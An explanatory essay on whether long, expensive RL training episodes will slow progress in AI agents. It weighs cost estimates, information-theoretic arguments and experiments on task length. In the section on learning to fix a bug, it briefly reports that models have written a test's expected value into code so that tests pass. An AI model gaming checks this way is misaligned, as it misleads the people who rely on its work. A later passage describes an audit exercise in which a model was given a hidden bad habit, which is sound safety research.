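# Will long, costly training episodes slow the progress of AI agents?

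## How agents learn from attempts, and what a long attempt costs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, opening files or filling in web pages. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next, often hundreds of times before it stops. Developers teach models to do this partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the behaviour that earned reward. One complete attempt, from the first step to the reward, is called an episode or a rollout. Longer tasks make for longer episodes, which cost more to run and take more time to produce a result.

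In 2025, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argued that this, together with some related limits, would hold agents back. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI laboratories, partly agreed. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected good feedback, better software around the model and plain effort to be enough. Both positions depend on how a model learns from an attempt and on what the attempt costs.

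### Learning to fix a bug

Suppose a shop's billing program charges some customers twice, and a developer wants a model that can find and repair such faults. In the first stage, pre-training, the model reads a very large body of text unrelated to the shop, much of it code. At every point it predicts the next token, the unit of text it reads and writes (about three quarters of an English word). Training then raises the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Bricken, interviewed by Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), described this as a very dense reward, because there is something to strengthen even when the model gave the correct token a probability of 1 per cent. A thousand lines of billing code yield thousands of such corrections, each tied to a particular token.

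A model fresh from pre-training can write plausible billing code, but it has not practiced opening an unfamiliar codebase, reproducing the double charge, tracing it and checking the repair. Developers give it that practice in an RL environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and a grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the usual coding setup. The task specifies a codebase at a particular version with failing tests, the environment supplies an operating system and tools, and the grader runs the tests once the agent has finished. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and it is called verifiable because an automatic check sets it. Douglas told Patel that clean signals like this finally made RL work for language models, at least in mathematics and competitive programming. The signals are not perfectly clean,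 because models have sometimes worked out what a test expects and written that value into the code.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train a model from rewards, compares many attempts at the same task. If the model makes 64 attempts on the billing program and 4 of them pass, the mean reward is 4/64, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.24. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A pass scores about +3.9 and a failure about −0.26. Training then makes the tokens that the model wrote in the passing attempts more likely, and those in the failing attempts slightly less likely.

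This only works if the attempts differ in outcome. The model learns nothing from a task it always solves. It also learns nothing when all 64 attempts fail, because every score is then zero. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this wastes the expensive attempts on the hardest tasks, even when most of their steps were correct. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

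### What one task costs

The computing cost of training on a task is, to a first approximation, a product of three numbers:

cost per task = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts per task

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated these quantities in August 2025. They used a price of $15 per million tokens, which customers then paid for the output of xAI's Grok 4 model. They reasoned that a laboratory could sell the same computing to customers, so it gives up the selling price when it trains. They assumed 64 attempts, a figure they attribute to the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. An attempt at a task from SWE-bench Verified, an older test built from real software bugs, took about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, the newest training tasks already took around 100,000 tokens per attempt, and Epoch AI had observed growth of about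 five times a year, which suggested 500,000 a year later.

| Tokens per attempt | One attempt | 64 attempts (one task) | Five uses of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.30 | $19 | $96 |
| 100,000 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |

The last column reflects the practice of reusing a task across several research and production runs. Mechanize considered five uses a conservative guess. It concluded that a laboratory about to spend $2,400 on computing for a task would be foolish to skimp on the task itself. Mechanize sells such tasks, so the inputs to its estimate are worth checking.

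At about the same time, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that each long attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and that a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task (Greenblatt 2025, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*). In the discussion below his post, he said that Erdil and colleagues overstated what laboratories would soon spend on the average environment, perhaps by ten times or more. He expected much of the training to use smaller tasks with fewer tokens, and he thought that selling prices exceed what laboratories pay for computing, easily by a factor of three. He also expected laboratories' spending on buying environments to be nearer a tenth of their spending on computing to train with them, because good tasks are harder to scale up quickly than chips.

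Much of this disagreement is about the average task, but the question here is about long tasks. Greenblatt accepted that the gap narrows considerably for the hardest software work, and a commenter pointed out that attempts at such work often use millions of tokens. Dividing the $480 by Greenblatt's factor of three gives $160, which is well within his own range. A few hundred dollars per long task per training run, in 2025 prices, seems a fair reading of both estimates.

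Those prices go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Attempts have grown about as long as Mechanize forecast. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained its flagship Qwen 3.8 model to build whole software projects from written descriptions. An attempt ran to about 700,000 tokens, and the model made 16 attempts per task. At the old price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost $168 per task. This is about a third of the $480, because making fewer attempts per task more than offsets their greater length. Even $168 is probably too high, because the 700,000 tokens include text that the model read as well as text that it wrote, and providers generally charge much less for reading.

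Larger token counts can overstate what an attempt costs. Liu and colleagues report totals for DeepSWE, a test made of 113 long software tasks, that average about 3 million tokens per attempt for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 17 million for the small Qwen3.8-27B. These were test runs, not training. The totals also imply roughly 60,000 to 120,000 tokens for every step the agent took, which is plausible only if the whole transcript is counted again each time the model processes it. Providers can store and reuse most of that text cheaply, so a 17-million-token attempt counted this way costs nowhere near 34 times as much as the 500,000-token attempt in the table.

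Developers also cannot cut the number of attempts at will. If a model has a 2 per cent pass rate on a task, 64 attempts have a 73 per cent chance of at least one success, while 16 attempts have a 28 per cent chance. Small groups of attempts save money on tasks that the model already solves fairly often, but on tasks at the edge of its ability, most small groups contain only failures.

### What "long" means, and how length hurts

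In this debate, "long" can refer to human working time, the agent's running time, or the number of tokens. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human working time. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The agent's running time is the clock time from its first step to the reward. If the tests for the billing program take forty minutes to run, each run adds forty minutes of running time and perhaps a few hundred tokens. Opening a dozen large files adds tens of thousands of tokens and hardly any running time. Human working time can also differ from running time, since a programmer might need a day for a repair that an agent finishes in an hour. A doubling of METR's time horizon therefore does not imply a doubling of training cost. Of the three quantities, only tokens appear in the cost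 formula, and they are unlikely to rise in a fixed ratio to human hours.

Long attempts can cause three problems, which have different remedies. The most obvious is that each attempt takes more computing, which the formula captures, though not completely. While a model works, it keeps intermediate results for all the text in its context, and *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling RL, notes that these can take up tens of gigabytes of memory for a single long attempt. Fewer attempts then fit on each processor, so each token may take more processor time as attempts get longer.

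Long attempts also delay each result. In one of the training runs that Wang and colleagues describe, which used a mid-sized Qwen model, the average attempt lasted 1.93 hours. But GRPO uses the rewards of the whole group, so it has to wait for the slowest of the 16 attempts, which took 2.96 hours on average. Nearly a tenth of the tasks took four hours or more. Processors that finish early sit idle unless the developer finds other work for them. Buying more processors allows more attempts to run at once but does little to shorten a single attempt, because each step depends on the one before.

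Developers can avoid some of the idling by starting new attempts before all the old ones have finished, but the model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself. Wang and colleagues kept the average lag to between 1 and 1.5 updates in their main comparisons. Even with a scheduling system designed for the purpose, the flagship model needed 75 hours for 48 updates. Liu and colleagues report 3.77 hours per update, or about six updates a day, when they trained Qwen3.8-27B with ordinary GRPO. Lower token prices would not make those updates much faster.

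Longer attempts also give the model less feedback per token. If each attempt ends in a single reward, an attempt of 500,000 tokens provides a twenty-fifth as much feedback per token as one of 20,000. When an attempt succeeds, training reinforces every token equally, including those the model spent on the wrong file before it found the double charge. An attempt with hours of correct setup and one bad patch at the end gets the same zero as one that was hopeless from the start. Over many attempts the useful steps should stand out, since they appear more often in the ones that pass, but developers want to keep the number of attempts small.

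Sparse feedback may also make attempts longer. For long software tasks, *SWE-MILE* (2026) compares training that rewards only the final result with training that also rewards milestones. Attempts got longer in every setup, mainly because later training included a larger share of harder tasks, but they grew most when training rewarded only the final result. If that holds generally, sparse feedback adds to computing costs and training time.

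Before today's agents existed, a version of this worry was already central to a forecast of when AI would transform the economy, by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated training computation as F × H × KP^α, where F is the computation the model performs per second of its experience, P is its number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of data points it needs. H is the "effective horizon length". AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes a definition of it as the amount of data, in seconds of the model's experience, that the model must process on average to tell whether a small change to it has improved or worsened its performance. Training computation is proportional to H, so a skill whose results take a day to judge needs 1,440 times as much as one whose results take a minute, other things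 being equal. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. Her median estimate ran from about 10^31 operations for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that her forecast has since fared badly because she underestimated a different input, the growth of effective computing power. The effective horizon can also be much shorter than an episode. Cotra's example was OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which learned to play strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game took about twenty.

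## The case that long episodes will slow agents down

Patel (2025) states the claim most plainly, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Douglas and Bricken had told Patel to expect reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, and he said he would bet against that forecast. Such agents operate ordinary software through the screen, and the test case was a tax return. The agent would search Patel's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages for receipts, write to people for missing invoices, decide which costs were business expenses, ask him about the doubtful ones and submit the form.

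### Three doubts about computer use

Patel's first reason was that an agent might have to do two hours' worth of work on a computer before anyone could see whether it had done the task correctly. Images and video also take more computing to process than text. He thought this should slow progress but did not estimate by how much. In his later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he remarked that an hour of video comes to about a million tokens, which allows a rough estimate. If an agent watched the screen continuously for two hours, at the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumed, one attempt would cost $30 and 64 attempts would cost $1,920. That is four times Mechanize's figure for a long coding task. The estimate is probably too high, because agents usually look at single screenshots between actions, and reading tokens costs less than writing them.

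Patel also pointed to a shortage of data. Language models learned from an enormous stock of text on the internet, but there is no comparable record of people using software. He cited Mechanize's point that all the text available in 1980 would have been far too little to train GPT-4, even with enough computing power. Pre-training largely determines a model's pass rate at the start of RL, so a model that has seen little of a kind of work needs more long attempts before one succeeds. Patel granted that text alone might already teach a model a good deal about how interfaces work, and that models might write practice applications for themselves.

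Patel's remaining reason was that methods that look simple in hindsight take years to perfect. DeepSeek trained R1 with verifiable rewards on mathematics and coding problems. That sounds simple, but by his count two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind (about eighteen months if one counts to the preview version of o1). He expected computer use to be harder because it involves a different kind of input and has much less data. This argument does not depend on the cost of each attempt.

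Despite these reasons for pessimism, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He expected impressive demonstrations before then. His forecast for computer use was therefore about two years later than Douglas and Bricken's.

### Learning on the job

Patel was more worried about continual learning, which means improving from experience on the job and keeping the improvement. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to publish and help write essays. He rated the models' work five out of ten. These tasks are short and involve only text, so neither the length of attempts nor the shortage of screen recordings can explain the poor results.

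Patel found that models did not keep improving as his human editors had. The editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended. Written instructions did not solve the problem. Patel compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student a page of notes. Even in programming, where text captures most of what matters, he found that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation because its summary of the earlier work left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He thought that if progress stopped in 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. Bricken thought existing methods and more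 data could automate such work within five years.

The problems of continual learning and long episodes have a common cause, though Patel did not present them as one problem: models learn less from each attempt than people do. An editor can learn from one comment on one clip, while GRPO needs to compare many attempts at the same task. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel put the number at hundreds to thousands, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. If models learned as much from each attempt as people do, it would hardly matter that an attempt took two hours.

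In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described how AI labs work around this by training in skills one at a time. They buy environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He recalled a dinner where a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, her next small task is different again, and nobody will build a training program for each one.

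The cost arithmetic supports him here. A few hundred dollars of computing per task, plus the cost of building the environment, is trivial for a skill that millions of customers use, but poor value for one that a single laboratory needs for a month. Patel thought it made sense to train agents to use browsers and terminals, and by June 2026 he was saying that even extremely inefficient training could pay off, because developers spread its cost over billions of sessions. But he objected that most jobs depend heavily on skills particular to one company, and he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

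Patel's more ambitious argument in the December essay is less convincing. He wrote that training models in skills beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not near if they will not. He took the laboratories' spending on such training as a sign that they privately do not expect models to learn on the job soon. But a company might teach its models Excel because customers will pay for that now, whatever it expects in three years.

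### Counting the missing capabilities

Erdil and Besiroglu also expected agents to take a long time, mostly for other reasons. Patel interviewed them in April 2025, when they were launching Mechanize. Since Mechanize sells RL environments, its founders gain if laboratories believe that agents still need a lot of training. Patel disclosed that he had invested in the company, so his complaint about training skills one by one runs against his financial interest.

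Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do every remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed about five years earlier. Besiroglu explained the reasoning. Over about ten years, the computing used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In that time AI had gained roughly three major capabilities, which were playing complex games, using language fluently, and abstract reasoning, including mathematics and code. That is about one capability per three orders of magnitude. He thought computing could grow by perhaps three or four more orders before AI would consume a substantial share of world output. He also thought AI might still lack coherence over very long tasks, agency and autonomy, and a full understanding of images and other media. At the old rate, the remaining growth in computing would bring only one of these, or slightly more.

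Patel objected that chat and reasoning had each taken only a little extra training on top of a pre-trained model, and asked why agency should be different. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in retrospect. In 2015 it would have required tens of thousands of processors, trillions of tokens of text and much more efficient models. He mentioned in passing that rollouts take very long, which was one reason developers had needed to make models faster. But his argument about capabilities does not depend on the cost of an attempt, so this remark is not enough to credit him and Erdil with Patel's argument.

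Erdil came closer to it a month earlier, in a conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett that Epoch AI published. They discussed a similar count of capabilities, and Erdil thought the rest of the decade might bring one more, which would probably not be agency. He also said it was more than 80 per cent likely that a trillion tokens of models making and carrying out plans could easily be enough to turn existing models into competent agents. Nobody had such data, so developers would have to generate it, and he said it was very hard to know what that would cost.

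At $15 per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost $15 million. If only 2 per cent of attempts succeeded and developers kept only those, a trillion tokens from successful attempts would cost $750 million, which is large but within reach of the biggest laboratories. The price of tokens was therefore probably not the main obstacle. Developers also needed enough varied tasks, with reliable graders, for models to learn something general from the successful attempts.

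Three capabilities in ten years are not much to extrapolate from, and the count depends on how one divides up the history. If image recognition and speech were listed separately, capabilities would seem to arrive more often and the expected wait would be shorter. Erdil admitted that he had no clear trend in agency to extrapolate. He relied partly on examples such as Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude got stuck in the Mount Moon cave for 48 hours, though it could probably have told a player how to get out. Erdil told Barnett that a clear, rapid improvement on a trustworthy test of agency would change his mind.

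### How much a model learns from a long attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated how little feedback a long attempt provides. He measured feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A model choosing among 100,000 possible tokens could gain at most about 16 bits from seeing the next one. By late pre-training the model can predict much of the text, so Ord put the gain at about 3 bits per token. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for the whole attempt. If the attempt runs to a million tokens, pre-training provides about three million times as much information per token.

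Ord's figure of a million tokens was a guess. METR had allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord supposed that about a million of those tokens were output. Two months earlier, Mechanize had given a figure of 100,000 tokens for new training tasks, which would reduce the ratio to 300,000. Ord's figure of 3 bits per token is also uncertain. He checked it against the estimated size of GPT-4, but the check is valid only if nearly all of the roughly 30 bits in each of the model's parameters store something useful. Even with a tenth of a bit per token and attempts of 100,000 tokens, the ratio would be 10,000.

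In November 2025, in an essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel added a point that Ord had made only in a footnote. How much a model learns from a given amount of computing depends on how many attempts the computing buys and on how much information each attempt yields. If the pass rate is p, a pass-or-fail result yields on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If training shows the model the correct answer instead, as pre-training does with each token, the model gains −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had given that answer.

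| Pass rate | Most bits from a pass-or-fail result | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |

At a pass rate of 1 per cent, a model needs about twelve attempts to gain the information that one attempt provides at 50 per cent. At 0.1 per cent it needs 88. Patel argued that training would spend most of its computing at low pass rates, because each tenfold improvement, such as from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 or from there to 1 in 1,000, takes about the same amount of computing. In practice pre-training covers most of that distance, so the objection is much weaker than it would be if laboratories applied RL to untrained models. The minimum pass rate of 2 to 3 per cent that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted corresponds to 0.14 to 0.19 bits per attempt, which is poor but usable.

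Longer tasks can make both problems worse. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the attempt. It will complete a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, and each attempt will yield up to 0.95 bits of information. On a 500-step task, the pass rate falls to 0.7 per cent and the maximum yield to 0.06 bits, so the model gains about 80 times less information per step. Real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so the decline should be gentler for them.

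Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected to how training uses the little information it gets. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an October episode of Patel's podcast, he compared RL to sucking supervision through a straw, because the single reward at the end applies equally to every step, including wrong turns. He called RL terrible but thought everything else was much worse.

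Ord qualified his own argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may not absorb everything that pre-training offers. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely matters. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit, though Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Patel also conceded that the bits from RL are very valuable, partly because text on the internet rarely shows a model how to correct its own mistakes.

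Results from training also fit badly with simple bit-counting. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge observed that RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and that ten can be enough for a strong gain. Developers can also train a model to imitate transcripts of its own successful attempts, which corrects it at every token. He reports that this works less well than RL, although it should work much better if bits per token were decisive. He thinks most of the extra bits concern incidental wording and obscure the part that matters for success. Millidge calls the post speculative and cites no experiments for these observations. Patel has moved some way towards his view, writing in June 2026 that RL's small, well-aimed changes may be an advantage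 because they leave the model's other abilities alone.

Millidge still agrees with Patel about pass rates. RL can improve a model only when the model can already do something fairly close to the required behaviour, so developers first train it on examples of similar work, which is called mid-training. The information argument therefore seems more useful for judging where RL can start than how fast it proceeds afterwards.

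Ord himself thought RL had succeeded because it teaches narrow skills deeply. He recalled Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems, which became superhuman at individual Atari games, although training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If language models behave similarly, long episodes need not prevent progress on the tasks that laboratories choose to train on, but they would slow progress on all the others, which is close to Patel's complaint about the macrophages.

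### Work that nobody can rehearse

By June 2026 Patel had a different explanation for slow progress in computer use. A computer can check whether an order went through about as easily as whether code passes its tests, yet coding had advanced much faster. In his essay on learning on the job, Patel argued that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. They can copy a codebase a thousand times, but if they sent a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can instead build imitations of Amazon, Slack and Gmail. Patel said this takes a great deal of labour, but he expected coding agents to take over the work and computer use to improve quickly after that.

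Other kinds of work are much harder to imitate. Building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected can take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can go back to the start and try again. GRPO learns nothing from a single attempt, because it has no others to compare it with. Other methods can use single attempts, but it is still hard to tell which of many thousands of actions mattered without repeating the work and varying them. Cheaper tokens would not help, because most of the delay comes from customers, courts and voters. This version of the argument about long episodes seems the most likely to hold up, though it applies to far fewer tasks than Patel's original claim about two-hour attempts.

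Laboratories hope that skills learned on short, repeatable tasks will carry over to such work. Patel saw a hint that they may not in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when customers give it long ones. Patel admitted that he might be reading too much into this, and he probably was, since Amodei was discussing how much text a model can handle, not how long a project lasts. Patel considers it an open question whether the skills will carry over.

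## The case that long episodes can be avoided or afforded

In their May 2025 interview, Patel asked Douglas and Bricken whether progress would slow as tasks got longer, since each one takes more computing before the model gets any signal. Bricken had some sympathy with the idea, but he said people practise the hard parts of a task separately, and he expected that models could do the same once they had mastered the basics. Douglas called the problem one of the big complexities and said progress in biology, for example, would depend partly on how long cells take to grow. For many other tasks, he expected laboratories to run enough attempts in parallel.

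Bricken's answer amounts to avoiding long episodes, and Douglas's to paying for them. Paying allows more attempts but does not shorten the wait for each result.

### Early rewards and paid help

Douglas was optimistic largely because of pre-training. He recalled that in RL papers from around 2017, performance stayed flat for a long time while the system learned the basic mechanics of its environment, and rose only when the system began to find easy rewards. Language models skip most of this flat period because they can already do some of the work. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, had a different advantage because every game ended in a result it could learn from. But it had no way to get a first reward on real-world tasks, and Douglas thought this made language models a better starting point for AGI.

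This addresses the concern that long tasks will produce no reward, at least for work that resembles what the model has read. It helps less where the model almost never succeeds. For those tasks, Douglas thought laboratories could pay people to break the work into steps, arrange exercises in order of difficulty and reward progress along the way. Alternatively, they could spend more on computing and let the model keep trying until it earns the final reward. For the billing program, a developer might give part of the reward for reproducing the double charge and part for finding the faulty function. The model would then learn something from an attempt that failed only at the last step, but someone would have to write and check the extra graders.

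Douglas inferred that laboratories in 2025 favoured computing over human-made training data, because the chip maker Nvidia had far more revenue than Scale AI, which sells such data. The comparison is crude, since Nvidia's chips also run models for customers. Patel objected that careful teaching ought to be more worthwhile for a model than for a person, because every copy of the model gets the skill. Douglas replied that laboratories were already doing some of this teaching and that the balance between it and computing would change over time.

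Patel worried that building such aids for every skill would take a decade. Bricken thought people also need more help than they notice. Teachers split homework into sub-questions, managers hold weekly meetings, and someone opening Photoshop for the first time usually looks for a demonstration. When Patel once claimed that people in normal jobs go a week without feedback, Douglas jokingly asked whether he had ever had a job. An agent preparing a tax return, for example, would get error messages and replies from suppliers long before it finished. Turning such signals into rewards is harder. Douglas said he often rejects a suggestion from Claude that is 90 per cent right and pastes in only the part he wants. A training program that counted this as a failure would wrongly penalise the model for a mostly correct suggestion.

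Douglas also argued that long tasks can be easier to grade than short ones. Checking whether a website stays up or whether an agent made money online is simple, even though the work behind either result is complicated. Judging every few tokens would be much more work. Longer tasks may therefore need less human effort per grader even as each attempt costs more, provided the model sometimes reaches the end.

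### Computer use as a matter of priorities

Douglas saw no fundamental difference between computer use and coding, though he acknowledged that feedback was slightly harder to arrange for computer use. Models could already recognise and locate objects in images, and he thought Patel was exaggerating the resources needed to process them. He blamed slow progress mainly on priorities. Laboratories were short of people, coding was more valuable and easier to make progress on, and researchers preferred working on skills they admired, such as competition mathematics, to working on filling in spreadsheets. He guessed that one person could solve a problem like searching a user's email for tax records in a month.

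Douglas's forecasts were more conditional than Patel's later essay suggested. He expected agents to book flights and apply a series of edits in Photoshop by May 2026, and to handle receipts for company expense reports by the end of that year. He expected them to handle a full tax return by then too, if someone at a laboratory cared enough to train a model on the tax code. That condition makes the forecast hard to test, because failure might only mean that nobody tried. Douglas admitted that he was keeping this excuse in reserve, though he did not expect to need it. He said he would be extremely surprised if even weakly reliable computer-use agents did not exist by May 2026, and that their absence would lengthen his timelines.

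Patel pointed out that the condition also implied that models would not do well on work outside their training. Douglas expected broader training to fix this. Early language models did well only on tasks that developers had tuned them for, while GPT-4, trained on much more, did well on a wide range of tasks. He thought the same would happen with RL. He and Bricken described an early test in which one Anthropic team gave a model a hidden bad habit and other teams had three days to find it. A version of Claude with the same investigative tools also found it, although nobody had trained it with RL for such work. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the exercise combined coding, language and scientific reasoning, all of which Claude had practised. Bricken also said that models learn from RL to abandon a bad approach and try another, but that this habit was not yet generalising incredibly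 well.

Douglas saw no limit to what a model could learn from a clean enough signal, but he conceded that there was no evidence that models could learn as fast as people do. Bricken suspected that size was part of the reason, since larger models learn from fewer examples. He compared a model of 2 trillion parameters with the 30 to 300 trillion synapses of a human brain, though he did not know how to convert parameters into synapses. A larger model also costs more per token, so using one would reduce the number of episodes needed but make each one more expensive.

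### Nines of reliability

A year earlier, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, an interview from March 2024, Douglas had explained the weakness of agents differently. Patel suggested that agents had not taken off because models could not stay with a task for hours. Douglas instead blamed a lack of "nines of reliability", meaning success 99 or 99.9 per cent of the time rather than 90. He thought a model that could not reliably chain small tasks together would hardly seem like an agent, so agents might arrive suddenly with the next larger model. Patel asked whether this was exactly the difficulty with long tasks, and Douglas agreed.

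By May 2025 Douglas had dropped this diagnosis. Models could now solve hard, well-defined problems, but they struggled with changes across many files and with vague tasks that required exploration. He thought success depended mainly on whether someone could give the model a good feedback loop. Bricken still thought the nines of reliability mattered, and he added that better prompts and scaffolding (the software, tools and memory around a model) would get much more out of existing models than most users realised.

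Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the arithmetic behind the nines. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, a model completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The longest task it completes with probability s therefore has

H = ln s / ln p

steps.

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
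|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would look like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

If the chance of a mistake at each step did not depend on earlier steps or on the task's length, laboratories would hardly need long episodes. A model with 99.9 per cent reliability would make about one mistake per 1,000 steps, whether it took them in one long task or in a hundred tasks of ten steps each. Failing a short task would narrow the mistake down to ten steps, while failing the long one would leave all 1,000 to search. Short tasks would therefore teach the model more per token and give results sooner.

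John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the creation of ChatGPT, suggested that task length might matter less than it seems. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, from May 2024, Patel asked him whether moving from five-minute tasks to tasks of an hour, a week and a month would take ten times more computing at each stage. Schulman expected longer tasks to be more expensive to train, but he doubted that the relationship would be so regular. He said that people probably use the same mental machinery to plan for next month and for a century ahead, and that a model that reaches a certain level might suddenly cope with much longer tasks.

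Schulman had seen models generalise from very little. About 30 examples taught an early version of ChatGPT to stop claiming abilities it lacked, such as sending emails, and it also stopped claiming abilities that the examples did not cover. But most training at the time dealt with single steps. Schulman expected large gains from training models on whole projects, and he did not claim that short tasks would be enough.

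### Testing whether short practice carries over

A proxy task is a shorter or simpler training task that developers hope will teach skills that carry over to longer work. Bricken's idea of rehearsing the hard parts is similar, although he offered no experimental evidence for it.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of a mistake stays the same as a task gets longer, using a task that is tedious but easy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but after 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had the right total less than half the time. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 per cent per turn to produce this, which is too high to fit its accuracy on the first turn, so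 the model was getting worse as it went along.

One cause was the growing length of the text, and another was the model's own mistakes. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers, and the more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with length alone, but earlier errors still affected them. Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models trained with RL to think before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. RL may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, or removing their earlier reasoning from the text may have helped. With thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5 could do 2,176 lookups and additions in a single response with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Laboratories are unlikely to have trained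 these models on this exercise, so the result gives some support to Bricken. But the exercise supplies the plan and all the necessary knowledge, which real work rarely does.

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on short tasks and tested it on longer ones. They chained school mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. For instance, a babysitter's earnings in the first problem would determine the price of a wallet in the second. The model received a reward only if its final answer was right. The three training methods below used equal amounts of computing.

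| Training | 1 problem | Chain of 2 | Chain of 3 | Chain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of 5 only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Chains growing from 1 to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

The untrained model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5 per cent of chains of two, almost twice what it achieved. Part of the shortfall may arise because chaining can put unusual numbers into the later problems, which makes them harder. Training on single problems barely helped with longer chains. Training only on chains of five did not help either, because so few attempts earned a reward.

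Training on gradually longer chains worked much better, and the benefit extended somewhat to chains longer than those used in training. A model trained on chains of up to three problems solved 15.6 per cent of chains of four, up from 6.7 per cent. After training on chains of up to five, it solved 2.2 per cent of chains of eight, where the original model had solved none. The training also helped with some other tasks. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, whereas ordinary RL on single problems raised it to 6.9 per cent. Accuracy on a set of geometry puzzles fell slightly.

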